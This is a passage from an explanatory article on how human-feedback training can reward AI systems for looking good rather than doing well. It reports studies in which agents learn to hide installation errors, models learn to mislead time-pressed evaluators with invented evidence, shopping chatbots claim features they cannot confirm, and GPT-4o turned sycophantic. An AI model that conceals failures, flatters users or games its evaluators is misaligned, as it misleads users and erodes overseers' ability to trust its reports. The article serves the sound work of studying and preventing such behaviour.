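With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. The table gives the average returns if CUDA installs successfully half the time.

| What the agent does | True return | Apparent return, h = 0.5 | Apparent return, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

If a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure (h = 0.5), training still teaches the agent to hide failures. This is deceptive inflation, because the policy appears to earn 4.5 but actually earns 3. At h = 0.9, the judge is suspicious enough that training picks the honest policy. The suspicion needed falls as the judge's dislike of concealment, r, grows. When r is 15, an h just over 0.25 is enough, but when r is 0, training favors hiding errors at any h below 1.

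A judge's suspicion doesn't always prevent a bad result. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1, because attempting CUDA with full logging returns −2.5 on average. But attempting it with errors hidden always looks better to the judge than stopping, since a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one is visible as a success. A trusting judge therefore gets an agent that tries CUDA and hides its failures. If the judge is suspicious, with h = 0.9, the problem becomes overjustification, where the agent makes the same ill-advised attempt with full logging because stopping would look like a cover-up.

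In a companion example, silence has the opposite meaning. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library, whose installer normally prints a message only when it fails. A verbose setting also reports success, but the judge dislikes the long output. Relative to stopping after Python, installing NumPy adds 5, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and verbose output after a success subtracts 1. If success and failure are equally likely, a quiet attempt has the highest true average value, 2, compared with 1.5 for a verbose one. But if the judge sees a silent log and thinks the probability of a quiet success is above 0.3, training picks an agent that skips NumPy and still gets credit for it. Below 0.3, training picks the verbose agent.

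Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training small reward models on a simulated judge's choice probabilities. The learned behaviour switched at the predicted threshold in every CUDA case and all but four NumPy cases. Because the simulated judge was built to fit the algebra, this result confirms the algebra but is not evidence about how people read logs.

Another of Lang's examples shows that a judge cannot always steer training to the right result by labelling strategically. An agent can choose a, b or c, where c is the best. The judge cannot distinguish the results of b and c, and an attempt at c occasionally produces a instead. If the judge rates the shared appearance of b and c above a, the agent picks b, because b produces that appearance every time. If the judge rates a higher, the agent picks a, so no set of labels makes c the preferred choice.

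### What stays unknown when the judge's beliefs are known

Part of the trouble is a false assumption in the software, which treats a judge with a partial view as one who sees everything. Suppose developers knew exactly what the judge believes on seeing each observation. They could then look for a return function that, once averaged over those beliefs, reproduces the labels. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited labels leave a set of candidates. Any two candidates differ by a constant plus a member of what they call the ambiguity:

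ker B ∩ im Γ

The table of beliefs, B, converts the returns of trajectories into an expected return for each observation. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves all the expected returns the same. Γ adds up the rewards of the states along each trajectory, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that these sums can produce. The ambiguity therefore consists of the changes to returns that a reward on states could produce but that would not affect the judge's labels.

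Two states from the CUDA example are enough to show the danger. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Suppose each kind of success is really worth 10, and the judge believes that 20% of successful logs come from agents that had switched them off. The labels depend only on the average

0.8 × (reward with errors logged) + 0.2 × (reward with errors hidden) = 10

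Rewards of 10 and 10 fit the judge's feedback, but so do rewards of 5 and 30. If CUDA installs successfully half the time and r = 1, a policy trained on the second pair has an expected reward of 13 for hiding errors and 1 for logging them. Developers who modelled the judge perfectly could still end up training the agent to conceal its failures.

The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example because rewards are additive. The judge can fully identify some other trajectories, including failed installations with and without Python, and their returns determine the value of stopping after Python. The only unknown left in the silent log's score is then the value of a quiet success, which the developers can solve for.

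Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four cases, two from each example, in which ordinary RLHF picked the wrong policy. Modelling the judge's view produced the best policy in three of them. It failed in the CUDA case with a 50% chance of success and h = 0.5, where the ambiguity remained and the learned reward was still higher for hiding errors. The CUDA case with a 10% chance of success had the same ambiguity, and they attribute its correct result to luck. Their theory can explain only the two NumPy successes.

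Correcting the model of the judge can make matters worse. Suppose two poor options look alike and a third, better option is plainly visible. Ordinary RLHF picks the third, but a method that accounts for the judge's beliefs may settle on a reward that fits every label and still ranks one of the poor options first. Developers would need a further rule for choosing cautiously among the rewards that fit the labels, which Lang and colleagues leave for future research.

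The developers would also need to know the judge's beliefs. When there is no ambiguity, a small enough error about those beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return, but the second error can be many times larger than the first. In the NumPy example, suppose the developers already know the value of stopping but underestimate the probability the judge assigns to a quiet success by 0.05. If the judge actually assigns 0.9, they infer a value of about 5.3 for NumPy instead of 5. If the judge assigns 0.1, they infer 10.

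Real judges don't have a probability for every possible history of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling the judges' expectations about a few features that matter. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach in theory, motivated by the robot hand that seemed on video to be grasping a ball. If developers knew that the judge believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the judge's approval as approval of grasping, and the robot would earn no reward for placing its hand in front of the camera.

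### A judge who knows the policy

In the limiting case where the judge knows the policy and how its environment works, and updates by Bayes' rule, J_obs equals J. The judge may still misjudge single trajectories, but these errors average out to zero because the average of correctly formed expectations is the overall expectation. In the CUDA example, a judge who knows that the agent always tries CUDA and hides its failures treats every silent log as a failure and scores it −5. If half the attempts succeed, the apparent return is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is the true return.

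Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. A judge who met them could work out the policy's average return in advance and would hardly need the log. The judge's beliefs must also change with every policy under consideration. If the agent stops hiding and the judge relaxes until h is below 5/6, the agent will gain by hiding again until the judge catches up. Judges can partly meet the conditions by learning how earlier work of the same kind turned out, provided somebody checks the results.

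### Experiments with people

Lang's results concern an idealised judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for real people to catch. They used tasks with known answers so they could compare approval with correctness.

For the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with PPO against either a reward model built for this task or a general one trained on the votes of chatbot users. Then 35 experienced readers saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs. Because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple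 tests, the training reward was 1 for passing the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run the code and write tests.

Training raised approval in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how approval changed, how often the evaluators were wrong, and how often they accepted an incorrect output as correct. The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

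| Task and reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the change. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

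The question-answering results no longer support the conclusion that Wen and colleagues drew from them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage and the policy received only its opening. They had GPT-4o check the openings, and it found too little information to settle the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The policy therefore had almost no way to learn to answer correctly, and could raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

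Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, used a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy, but kept the other changes, accuracy was hardly better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but something else in the original set-up must have contributed to the reward hacking.

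Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose. Their reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article against every answer, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. This fairly describes some real judges. But their original paper presented the set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. A hurried reader who has the passage can also still check a quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do.

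Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so Wen's finding that people accepted more of the trained models' mistakes stands. It is still unclear how often ordinary training produces such models, and the programming results are now the better evidence on that. However, about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true measure of correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, as one would expect if the narrow reward was to blame.

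In their critique of Wen's experiments, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. They doubt only that the experiments show how strong the effect is when paid annotators supply the labels.

### Giving judges more to see

Wen's readers had the facts they needed but ran out of time, whereas Lang's judge could not learn more by spending longer on the silent log. Better tools are a good remedy for lack of time. Wen and colleagues list several in which a language model helps the judge by breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer or debating it with another model. They note that researchers have rarely tried these tools on subtle, misleading errors. Each tool depends on the helper model having access to the evidence and not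 sharing the blind spots that the policy has learned to exploit.

When the judge cannot see the relevant facts, someone has to obtain them another way. Lang and colleagues mention the option of fully checking a small number of cases, which takes a lot of effort, and combining those labels with many that take little. This works only if some cases can be fully checked and those cases resemble the rest.

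Li and colleagues add a second model, called a monitor, which reads the complete record of what an agent did. The agent earns its usual reward for the result that the evaluator sees. The monitor then writes a critique that either points out deception or reports none, and a fixed verifier checks the critique against the record. A correct accusation earns the monitor c points and subtracts a multiple of c from the agent's reward. The monitor scores 0 for a correct report of no deception and loses c points for any false or unsupported critique. The monitor trains alongside the agent because a capable agent may learn to evade a monitor that never changes.

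They prove that the monitor reports accurately and the agent does not deceive at equilibrium if three conditions hold. Some policy must be both honest and truly best, the penalty must exceed whatever the agent could gain by deceiving, and the verifier's expected score must always be within c/2 of the correct one. The last condition ensures that good critiques score higher than bad ones. If c is 1, an honest report of no deception should score 0 and a false accusation −1. Errors of 0.4 could change these scores to −0.4 and −0.6, which preserves the order, while errors of 0.6 could reverse it.

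In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues report that their method mitigated deception 26.0% better than the strongest alternative in role-playing tasks. They also report that agents succeeded without deception 15.3% more often on a search task and 39.8% more often on a shopping task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. These results are encouraging for small agents whose actions software can record. The guarantee is harder to apply because its limit on the verifier's error must hold for every possible record and critique, which a good average score on a test set can't establish. The monitor also has access only to the record, so it could catch an agent that discards error messages but not one that cites a trial whose investigators left patients out.

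### Asking the model what it knows

The policy often has information that the judge lacks, such as whether the installation failed in the CUDA example. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, starts from this difference. As Lang and colleagues describe the proposal, judges with a partial view could give accurate feedback if they could question the AI system about the hidden state. Developers would then no longer need to model the judge's beliefs, but they would have to find and interpret the AI system's beliefs, which Lang and colleagues described in 2024 as an unsolved problem.

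Training the system to answer questions does not by itself reveal facts the judge cannot see, because the judge cannot check the answers against those facts. Suppose judges reward answers that they think are true. If an installation fails without leaving a trace, "the installation succeeded" may earn as much reward as the truth, or more. The labels then cannot distinguish a system that reports what it knows from one that reports what the judge will believe. Training models to confess their faults has a related weakness, because it depends on the model recognising its own defects and being willing to disclose them, as Li and colleagues point out.

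Researchers can try to read the answer from the network's internal activity instead. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as its input. The probe scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on the model that Wen and colleagues had trained themselves. The probe may have missed information that was there, but a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a faulty program may also have no internal representation of whether the program is faulty.

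Questioning or probing a system for a fact the judge cannot see works only if the system holds that fact and people can translate it into their own concepts. The difficulty of translation is close to Wentworth's pointers problem. Both conditions are reasonable to assume for a suppressed error message. But if an assistant has read only the published account of a screening trial, no question or probe will reveal the patients whom the investigators left out.

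## Consequences that come after the judgement

A judge can't know consequences that haven't happened yet. A customer who rates a shop's chatbot at the end of a conversation hasn't used the television it recommended, so the rating is a forecast of how the purchase will turn out. Much of the information behind that forecast came from the chatbot. If developers train on such ratings, the chatbot can earn more reward by helping customers choose well or by making them too optimistic.

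### Foresight value and hindsight value

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues define two quantities that distinguish these ways of earning a high rating. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including the facts about the products. Let z be the user's state of mind, which determines what they do next, and let U(s, z) be the utility they can then expect.

- **Foresight value** is the average of U(s, z) when s follows the user's own beliefs after the conversation.
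- **Hindsight value** is the average of U(s, z) when s follows the predictions of a world model, a system that simulates what happens next and has not seen the conversation.

The conversation affects both values through z, as it should, because good advice changes what people do. It also affects foresight value in a second way, by changing what the user expects each choice to bring.

For example, suppose a customer needs a television with an 8K screen, and a cheap model has a 10% chance of having one. Buying a suitable set is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot gives the true odds, the customer buys nothing and both foresight and hindsight value are 0. If the chatbot claims that the set has an 8K screen and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, the customer buys it. Foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Training on foresight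 value therefore rewards the claim, while training on hindsight value penalises it.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot could see all of this. The customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else.

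In training, a language model with 70 billion parameters simulated the judges. It played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two stores, chose an option or nothing, and picked the store with the better service. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice and used them to train chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

They scored true utility by a fixed rule. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Any other choice scored the lowest price among the options that met the requirement, divided by the price paid. If two televisions met the requirement, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scored 1 and buying the second scored 0.77.

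With ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. Liang and colleagues then repeated the training with simulated hindsight, in which the customer compared the stores after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The table gives the final results for the 7-billion-parameter shopping chatbot, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

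| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | End of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | End of the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked what they needed. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the information it had been given didn't include that set's resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set, which did have 8K resolution.

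The results for restaurants and courses followed the same pattern. Training also affected performance outside the training task. On a test of recognising invented answers to questions, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings in the shop, and 58% after training with hindsight.

To see whether real customers would react the same way, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online. Each had a shopping requirement to meet and talked to one of two chatbots, which gave prepared replies to a few standard questions. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

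| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are practically equal, so a company that compared the two chatbots on satisfaction at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Liang and colleagues found that these ratings correlated with true utility among users of the chatbot trained with hindsight, but they found no significant correlation among users of the other chatbot. A rating can therefore be informative about an honest adviser but stop being informative once developers train a chatbot to maximize it.

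This is good evidence that immediate ratings can mislead, but the size of the effect may be specific to this set-up. Participants spent about five minutes on an assigned purchase, and the chatbot was their only source of information about the features. Real customers can read reviews, and they may stop trusting a shop that has misled them.

The simulated judges are another source of uncertainty. In a separate check, the simulated customer preferred the same store as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%, and majority votes do not show how much individuals differ.

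### When the predicted outcome is wrong

A developer who simulates hindsight relies on the world model's predictions. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in those predictions do little harm to the incentive, because the chatbot's words cannot influence them. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 obtained with immediate ratings.

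This argument covers errors that affect all choices equally, but a world model can also overrate one choice. Suppose a course adviser can steer a student towards a statistics course with a true value of 0.6 or a coding course with a true value of 0.3, and the world model predicts 0.5 for statistics and 0.7 for coding. Training on the predicted outcomes rewards the adviser for getting the student into the coding course. If the student would choose statistics after hearing the facts, the adviser gets more reward by misrepresenting them, even though the conversation has no influence on the predictions.

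The shopping experiment was an easy test in this respect, because its world model only had to predict whether an item met a stated requirement. Predicting whether a course will lead to a job is much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

Even accurate hindsight can leave out better alternatives. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two models had, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model qualified, and the customer bought it. True utility was 770/950, or about 0.81. The customer had learned only that the purchase met the requirement, so the feedback did not account for the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues also trained with complete information about the options, which removes this gap but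 is rarely available outside a simulation.

Hindsight can also end too soon. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N further steps, the measured difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor that discounts each later step, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. The error shrinks exponentially with N, but it can start out very large. If each day brings a reward between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, a month of hindsight leaves a possible error of 73 points out of a total of 100. A year reduces it to about 2.5.

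### What people mean when they compare two clips

Judges can sometimes take an outcome into account without seeing it. Researchers have studied this closely in robotics and games, because judges there usually compare short clips of behaviour instead of whole tasks. The standard method assumes that judges consider only the partial return, the sum of the rewards earned within the clip, and uses that sum as the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula.

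In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that partial return, the sum of the rewards in a clip, is a poor description of how people choose between clips. In one of their examples, an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard method predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the first clip.

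They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. If the environment involves no chance,

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)]

where V*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal, so V*(start) is −5. After two steps towards it, V*(end) is −3 and regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away, V*(end) is −7 and regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If judges choose by regret, they pick the first clip with probability sigmoid(4), or about 98%.

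Regret also accounts for where a clip begins. Knox and colleagues compare two cars. One is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and the other escapes an almost certain crash with a scrape. The second car loses points for the scrape, so it has the lower partial return, but it also has the lower regret because its driver did as well as possible from a bad starting position.

When outcomes involve chance, regret depends on the quality of the decision and not on luck. The regret at each step is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

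The choice of model affects what labels can reveal. Suppose a safe action gives 0, while a risky one gives either −10 or a prize with equal probability. The risky action is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A judge who goes strictly by partial return ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. A judge who goes by regret ranks both risky outcomes above the safe one when the prize is 11, and below it when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels, covering every possible pair of clips, always identify the optimal policies.

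They also collected labels from people who compared clips of a delivery game on a grid. They report that regret predicted these choices better than partial return did and led to policies that served people's preferences better. But the regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best course of action, which is much easier in a small grid world than in medicine.

### How a good judge puts the future into a label

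If people judge by regret and the software assumes partial return, it might seem that the reward model must be badly wrong. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that the consequences are milder. The network then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is the negative of the regret for one step. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action at each step therefore acts optimally over the whole task, without looking ahead.

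An important point in favour of preference learning is that a label on a single reply can reflect what happens in later turns. Suppose a patient describes a pain, and a chatbot can either guess the cause at once or first ask where the pain spreads. Guessing leads to the right treatment 60% of the time, while asking first leads to it 90% of the time. The question doesn't help the patient by itself, but a doctor who knows what usually follows will prefer it, so the doctor's label includes the value of the later turns. In the terms used earlier, the objective is nonlocal to the reply but recoverable from it.

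The same reasoning helps explain why reward models work for chatbots. Developers normally train a chatbot to maximise the score of each reply separately, ignoring later turns. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify if the score is a reward. It is correct if the score is an advantage, because the judge has already taken the later turns into account.

Treating a learned advantage as a reward can still cause trouble when a system adds up scores over many steps. The best action in each state should score exactly 0, but a learned network's scores are slightly off. If some loop of actions totals more than 0, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it and never finishing. If every loop totals less than 0, the agent has a reason to finish even when it should carry on. In 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, using the scores this way changed performance in 75, and in 73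 of those the change was in the predicted direction.

A more basic problem is that the judge's forecast may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid reappears on the right, and so prefers the clip in which it moves left. A system that knows the real layout and assumes the person does too concludes that something valuable is on the left.

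Marklund and Van Roy propose modelling the judge's score for a clip as the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus V(end). V is the judge's own forecast of what follows the clip, and it may be mistaken. The false belief about the grid ends up in V, while the learned reward still reflects the wish for treasure. The system can discard V and plan with the reward and its own map. They prove that this works for a broad class of preferences, and in simulations the method recovered the reward even when the judge's beliefs were wrong.

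The proof requires the judge to believe that the events in a clip affect the future only temporarily, so it does not cover deaths or other irreversible harm. It also requires comparisons between many different clips that lead to the same states. Chatbot judges usually compare single replies to one prompt, and each reply leads to a different conversation. Their labels therefore determine the sum of reward and forecast but not how much each contributes.

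Even an expert's forecast depends on who acts next. Judging a clip by regret means assuming that the best policy takes over when the clip ends, but a user may not follow the advice. Suppose a strict exercise plan is worth 10 to someone who keeps to it and a modest plan is worth 5. If 20% of people keep to the strict plan and 80% to the modest one, and giving up is worth nothing, the plans are worth 2 and 4 on average. A judge who assumes that everyone keeps to the plan will prefer the strict one, even though it is worth less on average.

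Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object to regret for a related reason: judges may not know the best policy. Assmus and colleagues assume instead that judges add a rough forecast of how the policy they are watching will continue. The forecast matters less when the clip is longer. If γ is 0.9, an error in the forecast counts only about 14% as much for a 20-step clip as for a one-step clip. They also find that clips can be too long for their training method to work well.

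In all three models of the judge, training does not affect the forecast, but in the shopping experiment it did. Customers who might have predicted the value of a purchase fairly well from honest information predicted it poorly because the chatbot gave them false information. Good foresight makes a label useful only as long as the policy cannot raise its reward by distorting the judge's forecast.

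### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of immediate ratings failing in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

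The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

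The checks before release included the same kind of rating. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use, all of which seemed favourable. Its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

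*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when users come to regret following bad advice, but less when they never find out the advice was bad.

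Both accounts come from the company responsible, which described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. Still, the episode shows that a large developer can train and test a model on immediate approval and miss a fault that becomes clear within two days of release. It doesn't show that users misjudged the consequences of the model's advice, because many may have enjoyed the flattery, which would also raise ratings without improving their lives.

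### Immediate ratings and later outcomes

Later research has found similar preferences in other systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For every type of disempowerment the study considered, conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

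In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked to an objective AI system, an ordinary one, or one of two sycophantic ones. Users of the objective system rated their satisfaction about half a point lower on a five-point scale, and they were more likely than users of the ordinary system to become less confident. Losing confidence in a poorly founded opinion may be good for someone, but a developer who sees only the satisfaction ratings would learn to avoid causing it.

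Neither study followed people long enough to see how things turned out. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI system. The usual preference for advice from friends and family was weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Perceived helpfulness statistically accounted for about half of the difference. Training on perceived helpfulness could therefore also train the system to draw people away from those close to them. The effect was small, though, and whether it does harm depends on whether the AI system or friends and family give better advice.

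Other results are less worrying. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that personalising a chatbot over five sessions changed neither how warmly people felt towards it nor their general self-efficacy. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the group that used it and by 7.3 points in the control group. This was an exploratory analysis of the 173 people who answered the one-month questionnaire, and the advantage was smaller than after a week.

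The breakup study also shows roughly how much work it would take to replace immediate ratings with real outcomes. Changes in distress varied so much from person to person that a new trial would need about 230 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Developers would have to follow about 460 people for a month to learn which of two chatbots was better, whereas a customer can compare two conversations in a few minutes.

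## Rare cases and the top of the quality range

Even if developers followed users for months, they would still see only a sample, made up mostly of common cases. Training a reward model reduces its average error over the labelled answers, and an error on an answer that almost never appears barely changes that average. Optimisation then favours whichever answers score highest, however rare they were in the sample, so a reward model that is accurate on average can still be a bad target.

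### One wrong score in 10,000

Suppose the true utilities of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model scores 9,999 answers in 10,000 exactly right. The remaining answer has a true utility of 0 but gets a score of 2, higher than any correct score. About one random pair in 5,000 includes such an answer, so the reward model ranks 99.98% of pairs correctly, far more than the best real reward models do.

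Best-of-n sampling picks a worthless answer whenever at least one of the n candidates has the wrong score. Otherwise it picks the truly best candidate, whose true utility averages n/(n + 1). The expected true utility is therefore

(1 − 0.0001)^n · n/(n + 1)

| Answers written (n) | Chance of picking a worthless answer | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
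| 100 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, up to 2, while true utility peaks near n = 100. At n = 10,000, the user would do better with a random answer. If a fraction q of answers has this fault, the peak is near n = 1/√q. Making the fault a hundred times rarer therefore lets developers generate only ten times as many answers before true utility starts to fall.

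The direction of the error matters more than its size. If the reward model instead scored one excellent answer in 10,000 at −1, the average error would be about the same. But best-of-n sampling would only occasionally lose a good candidate, and expected true utility would stay close to n/(n + 1) for any n.

### Low error and high regret

Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this problem an error-regret mismatch: the reward model has low error on the data distribution, but the policy trained with that model has large regret in true return. They prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low regret even in the worst case. Yet they also prove that for any fixed expected test error, there are realistic data distributions that allow a mismatch.

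A simple case shows how both can be true. Suppose there are finitely many possible answers, the rarest has probability p in the data, and the reward model's average absolute error is ε. If the highest-scoring answer is not the truly best one, the errors on those two answers must together be at least as large as the difference in their true utility. Each answer carries a weight of at least p in the average, so the two errors add up to at most ε/p. Therefore

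regret ≤ ε / p

If p is 1/10,000, an average error of 0.00001 limits regret to 0.1. But if the developers set the acceptable error first, at 0.001, and a worthless answer makes up slightly less than 1/1,000 of the data, the reward model can overrate that answer by slightly more than 1 and still meet the target. When true utilities run from 0 to 1, this is enough to rank the worthless answer first, which makes regret as large as possible.

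So the guarantee requires an error well below the probability of the rarest answer, and a language model can write far more answers than anyone could label. Fluri and colleagues call data unsafe when it allows a mismatch, which happens essentially when the data doesn't cover important scenarios.

They also show that similar problems persist when developers regularise the policy, as RLHF does with a KL penalty. In the one-in-10,000 example with β = 0.2, the best policy under a KL penalty gives a worthless answer 7% of the time and has an average true utility of 0.75. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, those figures are 96% and 0.04. A developer who had tested only the stronger penalty would have little warning of this change.

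These results show what can happen, but they don't establish that ordinary labelling produces reward models with such faults, or that training finds the faults when they exist.

### Why training may miss the rare error

There is a good reason to think that reinforcement learning often misses them. PPO and GRPO are policy gradient methods, which make small changes to the policy based on the answers it currently gives. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified policy that turns a number for each answer, called a logit, into a probability. If every answer's logit can change independently, training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

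π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 therefore gets only a ten-thousandth of the push its score would otherwise produce. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy is wrong only about answers that start out rare enough, then for a limited time, training on the proxy gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward.

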